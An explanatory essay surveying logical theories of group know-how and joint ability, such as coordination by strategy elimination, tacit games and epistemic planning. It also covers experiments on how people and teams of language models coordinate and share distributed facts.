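The best-known logics of group ability define ability as the existence of a winning plan. Marc Pauly's coalition logic and the alternating-time temporal logic of Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman both use the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, "group A can ensure φ", which is true if the members of A have strategies that together bring about φ whatever everyone else does. By this standard, Ann and Ben can succeed, because the plan in which both go left works.

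*Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) added operators for individual and common knowledge. The logic can express, for example, that an agent who knows a fact can ensure that another agent eventually knows it too. But its strategies depend on the actual states of the system, even if the agent can't tell those states apart. The traveller's strategy can be "take the left road if it is the safe one, and otherwise take the right". The logic therefore counts her as able to reach prosperity, and as knowing that she can.

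Critics objected that she can't follow such a strategy. According to Naumov and Tao, Jamroga and van der Hoek distinguished knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing what it is. Van Benthem used the term "uniform" for strategies that choose the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. Protocols in the runs-and-systems model are uniform by definition, because they choose actions based on the agent's local state.

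The traveller knows how to reach prosperity only if a single uniform strategy gets her there in every situation she considers possible. "Always go left" is uniform, and it works if the left road happens to be safe, but that alone doesn't give her know-how.

Her know-how can also depend on her memory. In another example from Naumov and Tao, an earlier choice takes her to one of two forks that look identical but have their safe roads on opposite sides. If she remembers that choice, she knows which fork she has reached and which road to take. Otherwise, she knows only that one of the roads is safe.

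None of this helps Ann and Ben. The plan "Ann always goes left and Ben always goes left" is uniform, and both know that it works, but they know the same about the plan in which both always go right. In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007) report that Jamroga and van der Hoek recognised this problem and added further operators for cooperation. But these operators require the members to communicate, or a third party to choose the plan for them.

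### Know-how spread across a group

Group members may also not know their parts because each has only some of the relevant information. Naumov and Tao define a group's know-how using distributed knowledge. Under their definition, a group knows how to reach a goal if one joint action works in every state consistent with its members' pooled information.

One of their diagrams has a goal state and three starting states, which we can number 1 to 3. Agents a, b and c each vote left or right, and the majority decides where the system goes next. A majority for left leads to the goal from state 1, while states 2 and 3 require a majority for right. Agent a can't tell state 1 from state 2, agent c can't tell state 2 from state 3, and agent b can't tell any of the three apart.

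Suppose the system is in state 2. Any two agents can decide the vote, so a and b know that they could reach the goal by voting the same way. But neither can rule out state 1, so they don't know which way to vote. Agents b and c together know how to reach the goal, because c can rule out state 1 and voting right works in both other states. But b can't rule out state 1 on its own, so it doesn't know that it should vote right unless c tells it.

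*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends this kind of know-how to plans with several steps and to actions that no member can perform alone, such as moving a heavy couch. In its main example, a patient has two health problems. Doctor 1 knows that the patient has the first problem but not whether the patient has the second, while Doctor 2 knows about the second but not the first. The right treatment for each problem depends on whether the patient also has the other, so neither doctor knows how to cure even the problem they are sure about. Their pooled information is enough to determine both treatments, so together they know how to cure the patient.

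The doctors can't reliably use this know-how without communicating. In Liu and Wang's definition, a group's strategy assigns an action to each state of the group's pooled information. But Doctor 1 must act on her own local state, which is the same whether the patient has both problems or only the first. So if a treatment is only for patients with both problems, the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem rules it out for her.

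One message in each direction would be enough. A single message might be enough if the doctors can treat the patient one after the other. If Doctor 2 tells Doctor 1 about the second problem and then sees her give the treatment for both problems, he can infer that the patient also has the first.

Liu and Wang also describe a simpler case, in which each treatment works regardless of the other problem. Each doctor knows how to cure one problem, so they can cure both without exchanging messages. But separate know-how doesn't always combine this way. One agent may know how to open a door and another how to close it, but they can't do both at once. Two plans may also take different numbers of steps, so that one group reaches its goal first and can't maintain it until the other group finishes.

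### Joint ability by elimination

Ann and Ben have all the relevant information about their task, so pooling it wouldn't help. They need a reason to choose one working plan over another. Ghaderi and colleagues look for such reasons by letting agents discard poor strategies, in a procedure similar to one from game theory. Each agent begins with every strategy that it could follow, meaning that it always knows which action the strategy requires. In each round, it compares its remaining strategies as follows:

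- Strategy σ is at least as good as strategy τ if the agent believes that, whenever τ would reach the goal with strategies the others still have, σ would too.
- The agent drops τ if it has some σ that is at least as good as τ, while τ isn't at least as good as σ.

A group has joint ability if every combination of the strategies that survive all the rounds reaches the goal. Every combination must work because agents who can't communicate have no way to pick out one that does.

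In the left-or-right task, going left works if the other agent goes left, and going right works if the other agent goes right. Neither choice is at least as good as the other in every case, so Ann and Ben rule out neither. One of the remaining combinations is that Ann goes left and Ben goes right, which fails, so they lack joint ability.

Ghaderi and colleagues test their definition on a family of small games, retold here with a coin and two lamps. Ann sees which side of the coin is up, then lights her lamp or leaves it off. Ben can't see the coin, but he sees Ann's lamp and then lights his own or leaves it off. All of this is common knowledge. The table shows which outcomes count as success for three different goals; all other outcomes are failures.

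| Coin | Ann's lamp | Ben's lamp | Strict goal | Looser goal | Loosest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | on | off | yes | yes | yes |
| Tails | off | on | yes | yes | yes |
| Heads | off | off | no | yes | yes |
| Tails | on | on | no | yes | yes |
| Tails | off | off | no | no | yes |

Ann and Ben can achieve the strict goal. Ann must light her lamp for heads and leave it off for tails, since anything else is certain to fail. Ben can work this out, so he can tell from her lamp which way the coin landed, and he does the opposite of what she did.

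The looser goal accepts two more outcomes, but Ann and Ben can no longer be sure of success. Ben must leave his lamp off for heads and light it for tails, while Ann may do as she likes, so she could light her lamp to signal heads or to signal tails. Either code would work if Ben knew which one she was using, but neither is better than the other, so the elimination procedure drops nothing.

The loosest goal accepts one further outcome, and this restores their joint ability. The procedure takes two rounds. In the first round:

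- **Ann sees tails.** Leaving her lamp off is certain to succeed. Lighting it succeeds only if Ben then lights his, so she drops this option.
- **Ann sees heads.** Either choice succeeds if Ben responds to it by leaving his lamp off. She keeps both.
- **Ben sees that Ann's lamp is off.** Leaving his own off succeeds for both heads and tails, while lighting it succeeds only for tails. He drops lighting it.
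- **Ben sees that Ann's lamp is on.** He should leave his off for heads and light it for tails. He keeps both options.

They could still fail, because Ann might light her lamp for heads and Ben might respond by lighting his. In the second round, Ben takes into account that Ann no longer lights her lamp for tails, so a lit lamp must mean heads, and he rules out lighting his own in response. Ann takes into account that Ben will leave his lamp off if hers is off. For heads, leaving hers off is therefore certain to work, while lighting it might not, so she rules out lighting it. Both now leave their lamps off whichever way the coin lands, which always succeeds.

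This plan would have worked from the beginning, but so would the one for the strict goal. The elimination procedure gave Ann and Ben a reason to settle on the same plan.

### When beliefs about the task are wrong

The procedure uses beliefs, which can be false. Ghaderi and colleagues show that, even for the strict goal, it isn't enough for Ben to believe correctly that Ann knows how the coin lies. Suppose the coin shows heads and Ann knows it, but Ben thinks she knows it shows tails. He expects her to leave her lamp off. If she lights it, he will think they have already failed, so he has no reason to prefer one response over the other. Ann lights her lamp, and Ben may respond by lighting his, which makes them fail.

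In *Epistemic JAADL*, Liu, Liang and Liu (2023) built this kind of elimination into a logic in which software can check statements about joint ability. They require strategies to be uniform, and they work through the whole procedure for the strict goal, where it ends after one round.

They also describe two robots that want to move a carriage from position 0 to position 1. The carriage moves only if exactly one robot pushes, and its direction depends on which one pushes. From position 0, Robot 1 must push while Robot 2 waits. If both know where the carriage is, Robot 1 rules out waiting and Robot 2 rules out pushing in the first round, and they succeed.

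Now suppose Robot 1 thinks the carriage is at position 2. Robot 2 would have to push it from there to position 1, so Robot 1 decides to wait. Robot 2 thinks the carriage is already at position 1, where it will stay if both push or both wait, so Robot 2 may do either. Whichever it chooses, the robots fail because Robot 1 waits. Robot 1 correctly believes that they have a winning plan but is mistaken about which plan it is.

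Liu and colleagues' general method of checking for joint ability takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, even if strategies depend only on the current state. If the designer fixes the number of elimination rounds, the memory required grows only polynomially. Many groups that have joint ability need only a few rounds, so a small fixed number may often be enough.

### Tacit games

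*The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke, 2017) assumes that the agents reason less. In a tacit game, the members of a group can't communicate reliably. The agents share a goal and know the structure of the game. They choose an action that guarantees success if they have one, and never choose an action that guarantees failure. All of this is common knowledge.

Two such agents can guarantee success if, after both rule out actions that are certain to fail, at least one of them has an action that is certain to succeed. If Ann and Ben succeed only when both go left, each can rule out going right, so both go left. If both going right also counts as success, neither can rule out either direction, and they face the original problem again. As with the lamps, adding an acceptable outcome makes the task harder.

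Agents who can't communicate may also be able to secure each of two goals but not both. Suppose one goal fails only if Ann goes left and Ben goes right, and another fails only if Ann goes right and Ben goes left. Ann alone can secure the first goal by going right or the second by going left, but she and Ben achieve both only if they go the same way. In coalition logic, by contrast, if Ann alone can secure one goal and Ben alone can secure another, the pair can always secure both. Hawke concludes that coalition logic assumes the members can communicate and make binding agreements.

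Hawke's rule needs to change when someone outside the group can interfere. Suppose Ann and Ben are guaranteed to succeed only if both go right, but other combinations could also work if the outsider doesn't interfere. Intuitively, both should go right. But going left isn't certain to fail, so the rule doesn't eliminate it. Hawke tentatively suggests that agents instead eliminate any action that isn't part of a combination guaranteed to succeed.

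People may be able to coordinate in more cases than these theories suggest. Hawke notes that, since Thomas Schelling's work in 1960, researchers have mostly explained coordination by what stands out to people or how they frame a choice. For example, two people who both see left as the obvious choice may each choose it without communicating. Hawke sets such effects aside, and Ghaderi and colleagues likewise assume that the agents have no conventions to rely on. Their negative results therefore show only that the structure of the task gives the agents no reason to choose one plan, and people might still find some other reason.

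### Planning from another agent's point of view

Ann and Ben's problem would disappear if Ben could see which way Ann went before he chose. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who act one at a time and share a goal, but never agree on a plan. Each agent makes a plan that includes the others' actions and checks it from the others' points of view.

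In their example, a woman going on holiday wants to lend her apartment to a friend. She could leave the key under the doormat, and the friend could take it and open the door. Each action is possible and together they achieve the goal, so this would count as a plan in ordinary planning. But the friend won't know where the key is. He might find it if he looked under the mat, but he has no way of knowing that, so she can't expect him to look there. If she considers the plan from his point of view, she will notice the problem and add a phone call.

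She doesn't need to tell him to take the key and open the door, because he can work that out once he knows where it is. Engesser and colleagues write the condition for the last two steps as

K_owner((call)) K_friend((take key)) "the friend has the key"

where ((a))φ means that action a is possible and will make φ true. The owner must know that she can call, and that the friend will then know that he can get the key by looking under the mat. For longer plans, each further step adds another K for the agent who takes it. Like the person who signed the contract in Ben-Zvi and Moses's example, the owner needs to know what someone else will know later.

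An agent may be able to join in a plan that it couldn't have found at the start. In another example, Agent 1 has a letter for Agent 3 but can pass it only to Agent 2. Agent 2 doesn't know whether the letter is for itself or Agent 3 until it reads the envelope. Agent 1 can foresee that Agent 2 will find this out, and pass it the letter. Agent 2 can also make a conditional plan beforehand to keep the letter if it is the addressee and otherwise pass it to Agent 3.

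### When separate plans deadlock or loop

A group can fail even when each agent has a plan that would certainly work if everyone followed it, because the agents' plans may differ. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, show how the outcome depends on which plans the agents prefer.

Suppose either of two agents can achieve the goal with one action, such as switching on a light. Lazy agents prefer plans in which somebody else acts. If both agents are lazy, each expects the other to switch on the light, so they wait forever.

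Eager agents prefer to act themselves, which prevents this deadlock but can lead to a loop. In Bolander and colleagues' example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to get it to either end. One agent can move it one cell left, and the other can move it one cell right. If each always prefers its own move, they may keep moving the piece back and forth.

Agents can solve this by choosing the shortest plan and preferring their own actions only when plans are equally short. Once one agent has moved the piece left, the left end is one step away and the right end is three. The other agent then does nothing, and the first finishes the job. Bolander and colleagues prove that this method always succeeds if all the agents have the same information and their plans cover every possible situation from which they can still reach the goal. The agents agree on how many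 steps remain, and each action reduces that number by at least one, so they can't loop.

If their information differs, the agents also need to measure a plan's length in the right way. Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but the left-moving agent thinks it may be in cell 3 or 4, and the right-moving agent thinks it may be in cell 2 or 3. Each considers the worst case:

| Plan | Steps according to the left-moving agent | Steps according to the right-moving agent | Steps according to whoever has to act |
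|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the left end | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Move to the right end | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If each agent relies on its own estimate, it prefers the plan in which the other agent acts, so they deadlock. If both use the estimate of the agent who would carry out each plan, the two plans are equally long. Each agent is then willing to move, and whichever moves first makes its own plan the shorter one.

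Even this method can fail when the agents know different things about the goal. Suppose both ends are acceptable, but the left-moving agent knows only that the left end is acceptable, and the right-moving agent knows only that the right end is. Each agent then has only one plan that it knows will work, so changing how the agents choose between plans can't stop them from undoing each other's moves. Bolander and colleagues conclude that, for any group of two or more such agents, there is a solvable task that they may never finish.

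A well-chosen message can make success certain in some of these tasks. Bolander and colleagues describe two robots that must pass each other in a corridor with one side space. Each robot knows only its own destination. If they knew both destinations, they could finish in five moves. They can still be sure of finishing if a robot can announce its arrival by visibly powering down, but they then need seven moves, not counting the announcement. This is because one robot must first make room for the other, which then moves to a position where it can let the first robot through to any possible destination.

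The robots might not need the announcement if they could learn more from each other's actions. The agents in these proofs respond only to the current state and don't consider why another agent made a move. If they did, the right-moving agent could infer from seeing the chess piece moved left that the left end is also acceptable. Bolander and colleagues suggest that a robot could likewise reveal its destination by staying there for a turn.

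## Experiments with people and language models

The theories of joint ability describe agents who reason well about one another. Real agents may fail to obtain the knowledge a task requires, or have it and fail to act on it. Experiments with people and language models can help tell these two failures apart, although many measure only whether a group succeeds.

### The butcher and the baker

In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a study of people who faced a choice much like the two generals'. A baker can make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns are profitable only if a butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher will do so only if the price is high enough. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

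The participants played in pairs and differed in what they knew about each other. The table gives approximate rates of joint work from two accounts, the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) and the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Both accounts give a single figure for the two middle levels.

| What the baker knows | Harvard Gazette | Association for Psychological Science |
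|---|---|---|
| The price is high | 15% | 10% |
| Also that the butcher knows the price | 50% | Just under half |
| Also that the butcher knows that the baker knows it | 50% | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker has announced the price to both | 85% | 90% |

The reasoning from the electronic mail game suggests that nobody should choose joint work in the first three rows. In the second row, the butcher doesn't know that the baker has heard the price, so he is in the same position as the baker in the first row. If butchers choose as bakers do, only about 15% of them will make hot dogs, yet about half the bakers make buns. Bakers in the third row have a better chance of finding a partner, because they face butchers with second-level knowledge, about half of whom cooperate.

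People therefore take risks that the theory rules out for players whose rationality is common knowledge. In theory, even common knowledge doesn't guarantee coordination, but people take these risks much more often after a public announcement.

### Six people and a threshold

Later experiments with larger groups found a smaller effect. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, reports online games in which each member of a group of six could keep or contribute 30 cents. The games required two, four or six contributors. If enough members contributed, the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money.

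Participants with common knowledge knew that everyone had seen the same threshold, while those with private knowledge couldn't be sure that anyone else had. In the first experiment, with 2,252 participants, 76% of those with common knowledge contributed, compared with 69% of those with private knowledge. In the second, with 1,859 participants, the rates were 80% and 74%. The gap may be narrower than in the bakery because participants with private knowledge could still guess that the others had read similar instructions.

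A small difference in how often individuals contribute can greatly change a group's chance of success. In the first experiment, when all six members had to contribute, 78% of people did so with common knowledge and 65% with private knowledge. A randomly formed group would therefore succeed with probability 0.78⁶, or about 23%, with common knowledge and 0.65⁶, or about 8%, with private knowledge.

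Even with common knowledge, a contributor could expect to lose money on average when everyone had to contribute. Contributors doubled their 30 cents if the other five contributed and lost it otherwise, so to come out ahead on average they needed the chance of all five contributing to be more than 1/2. At a contribution rate of 78%, that chance was 0.78⁵, or about 0.29.

Deutchman also asked participants how many others they expected to contribute. Those with common knowledge expected more contributors, and in the second experiment they were about 9 points more certain on a scale of 0 to 100. These expectations statistically accounted for the effect of common knowledge on contributions. This supports the idea that common knowledge helps people predict what others will do, although the experimenters did not vary the expectations directly. In a separate study, Deutchman found that by the age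 of six, children can use common knowledge to coordinate.

### Coffee before nine

In these experiments, the instructions described what the other players knew. People usually have to work this out for themselves. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested whether they can, using a game called the Canteen Dilemma.

Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They can go to the canteen for coffee or straight to their offices. They do best if both go to the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

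Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both colleagues arrive before 9:00, because the other arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. Someone who arrives at 8:30 also knows that the other knows this. Arriving another ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge, but it never becomes common knowledge that both arrive before 9:00.

No arrival time is early enough to make the canteen a safe choice. Suppose a player who arrives at 8:20 goes there. To be sure of matching, a colleague who arrives at 8:30 must go too, and so must a player who arrives at 8:40. The same reasoning continues until a player who arrives at 9:00 must go to the canteen, which the rules forbid. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

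In the main experiment, 680 people started with 10 dollars each and played up to ten rounds. A player could lose up to 9.21 dollars from a single mismatch. If both players had always gone to the office with full confidence, each would have finished with 9.80 dollars. On average, participants kept 2.36 dollars, and only 14% of pairs finished ten rounds with money left.

Across this experiment and two with university students, about 90% of people who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, but only about half of those who arrived at 8:50 did. In pairs where someone arrived at 8:50, the two people made different choices almost half the time. The choices at these two times changed little over the rounds, despite the losses.

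These players could have understood the problem but doubted that their colleagues did. To test this, Bolander et al. asked what time would be safe if the pair could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4% answered that no time was safe. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Some may have meant "common knowledge" in the everyday sense, but the answers to the first question suggest that the players themselves misjudged what is safe.

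The players had all the information they needed to see the danger. They concluded too much from it because they treated a few levels of knowledge as if there were infinitely many.

### What people infer from public events

The loudspeaker in the bakery experiment might have encouraged people to work together without making them think about what their partners knew. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) therefore asked people directly what characters in stories believed, in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In one story, two neighbours see a car crash together. In another version of this story, one neighbour secretly learns that the other saw the crash.

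After a public event, participants were 88% confident that the characters knew about the event itself. Their confidence was 76% for beliefs with two levels of nesting, 74% for four and 73% for six. Confidence fell much more steeply when the event was not public. This suggests that people treat a public event as a reason to attribute deeply nested knowledge to others, even though they can't keep track of each level.

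Participants also made the kind of mistake that could explain the canteen results. When one character had learned of the event secretly, 23% of participants still thought that arbitrarily deep beliefs were justified, compared with 63% for public events. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured what participants thought about the characters, not whether they would act on similar beliefs themselves.

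### Teams of language models with hidden facts

Another difficulty in teams of language models is that members often don't pass on facts that the others lack. Researchers have studied this with a test from social psychology called a hidden profile. All members share some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also has facts of its own. The right answer is distributed knowledge, since it follows from all the facts together but no member can work it out alone.

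*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to take refuge: West City across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill. The shared facts make North Hill look worst, because its school lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents have facts about a fire and a supply truck that rule out the tunnel in the same way.

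The agents discuss the options over several rounds before deciding, but they aren't told that their information differs. Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best teams, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while a single copy of that model with all the facts reached 98.1%.

Groups of people have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, the results were as follows.

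| Condition | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Split facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them from other agents. A model can therefore be good at solving a problem without being good at finding out what its partners know.

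Larger teams of GPT-4.1 generally did worse. Teams of three reached 51.4%, teams of four 32.1% and teams of seven 2.3%. But each team size had its own tasks, and teams of seven had only five, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the decline.

### Sharing facts and combining them

A team can fail a hidden-profile task because its members don't share the facts, or because they share them but don't combine them. Li and colleagues separated these causes by changing the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

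| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the researchers put every fact into the first messages, the agents almost always chose correctly. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed in free discussion mainly because they did not get all the facts. A summary helped less because it could contain only what the agents had already disclosed.

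The third row shows how a designer can improve a discussion without giving every agent every fact. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and says what is still uncertain. The agents still don't know which facts the others lack.

The gains might be smaller on other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash teams were right 55.0% of the time across the full benchmark, but only 17.3% of the time in free discussion on these 18 tasks, so these tasks left an unusually large amount of room for improvement.

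Li and colleagues attribute the failures to agents not considering what others might know but have not yet said. An agent may also fail to see why its own fact matters, as the river level may seem unimportant to an agent that hasn't heard about the dam. Li and colleagues' tests with instructions suggest that awareness is only part of the problem. On the three tasks in the previous section, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. *BASIS* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which agents on the same benchmark are told to consider what each of the others may know, lack or believe.

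Disagreement can also keep a discussion going long enough for facts to come out. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same instruction reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fixed rule to dissent can therefore harm a team that already shares its facts. *Consilience* (2026) proposes a controller that decides during the discussion when to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement, challenge a conclusion or stop.

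### When sharing isn't enough

In other tasks, combining the information is hard even after agents have exchanged it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides data among agents that must compute one answer, for example by sorting a list when each agent holds only part of it. Across its 54 configurations, performance falls sharply as tasks become more complex and teams grow. In *PerspectiveGap*'s (2026) summary of this result, agents sometimes exchange enough information but fail to turn it into a correct joint answer.

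This is consistent with the results on hidden profiles, where an agent needs to connect only a few short facts to choose North Hill. Sorting a divided list requires the agents to process all the data correctly and agree on how the parts fit together, and they can still fail at this when they have received all the necessary information.

An agent may also fail to find a relevant fact in its own documents. *TeamGym* (2026) tests for this with problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. In one condition, a single model receives all the relevant facts. In the second, a team receives the same facts divided among its members. In the third, the members receive longer source material that contains their facts. The difference in performance between the first two conditions measures what the team loses in communication, and the difference between the last two measures what it loses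 because agents have to find the facts.

The failure can start before the agents exchange any messages, because an agent that writes instructions for the others may leave out something they need. PerspectiveGap tests for such omissions by examining the instructions, which show directly what each agent received. A failed task could have several explanations.

### Paying for communication

Discussion between agents uses computing power that a designer could use for more independent attempts. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with independent agents that use the same number of tokens, the units of text a model produces.

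Their most demanding comparison counts the independent agents as successful if at least one of them is right. If each has probability p of answering a given question correctly, independently of the others, n agents succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

No method of choosing among their answers can do better than this. A team that beats it must have produced right answers through communication.

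On HiddenBench's tasks for four agents, GPT-4.1 agents were right 7.2% of the time before discussion and 32.1% afterwards. If a discussion used as much compute as eight independent answers, the chance that at least one of those answers was right could be as high as 1 − 0.928⁸, or about 45%. The team's improvement would then be less impressive than it looks, although someone would still have to identify the right answer among the eight.

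He and colleagues found that existing team methods didn't beat a majority vote that used the same amount of compute when every agent had the same information. When the facts were split among the agents, teams whose agents shared them did better than the strongest baseline. With Qwen3.8-27B, a model released in 2026, the improvement was about a third. This fits the theory, because agents that all see the same facts have no distributed knowledge to gain by talking.

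They also tested agents with limited attention. Each agent could read one message or give its turn to read to another agent. Although the agents were identical, some spontaneously became hubs, collecting enough turns to read everyone's facts. This raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. Like Claire with the two painters, a hub could then know what had been spread across the group.

When the experimenters limited how many turns one agent could collect, the team had to build a chain of relays instead. New teams whose instructions described the organisation the earlier agents had developed beat the most demanding comparison with less than half as many tokens. Agents that know their roles in advance don't have to send messages to negotiate them.

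Training can also make agents share more. He and colleagues trained models mainly on messages that agents wrote before reading anyone else's, keeping only those that covered all the writer's private facts. They then repeated the process with messages from the improved model. After the second round, teams using a 9-billion-parameter model beat the most demanding comparison, and the improvements carried over to HiddenBench. The training rewarded the step that HiddenBench teams usually missed, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to reason about what others lacked, because a habit of always disclosing private facts would have the same effect.

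### Networks of agents

In a hidden profile, each agent can help by sharing its facts. In network tasks, an agent also needs to know what others are going to do. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests language models on five tasks in which agents pass messages through a network:

- In consensus, all agents must choose the same value.
- In leader election, they must choose exactly one leader.
- In colouring, agents joined by a link must choose different colours.
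- In matching, agents must pair up with neighbours.
- In vertex cover, they must select a group that includes at least one end of every link.

The table gives average scores for four of the ten models, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
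| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

All these models are more than a year old, so the scores matter less than the differences between tasks. Most models did much better at consensus than at colouring. One likely reason is that agents can move towards consensus by copying their neighbours, but they can't solve colouring that way. If two linked agents both have red and both switch to blue, they still clash, so each needs to know whether the other is about to switch, as with the two cars at the junction.

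A priority order would help here too. For example, linked agents could agree that only the one whose name comes first alphabetically will switch. The scores measure only success, so they don't show whether agents failed because they had wrong beliefs about their neighbours' plans. An agent could know which colours its neighbours had chosen and still pick one of those colours by mistake. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask each agent to predict its neighbours' next choices before making its own.

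### Matching without messages

Ann and Ben had no reason to prefer left or right, but people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether language models can do the same. In one example, two agents must choose the same number between 1 and 100 without communicating. If they chose at random, they would match about once in a hundred attempts.

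Two agents can often match without knowing anything about each other. Two copies of one model may choose the same number because they have the same training. Matches between different models are harder to explain this way, but models trained on similar text may still have similar preferences. An experimenter could test for this by asking each model to choose a number both with and without a partner to match. If a model chose the same number either way, a match would not be evidence that it had reasoned about its partner.

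*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* points out that people and models may fail to coordinate if different things stand out to them and they can communicate only a little. A model that relies on its own preferences could therefore coordinate with other models but fail when its partner is a person. To adapt, it would need to know what stands out to that person or be able to ask.
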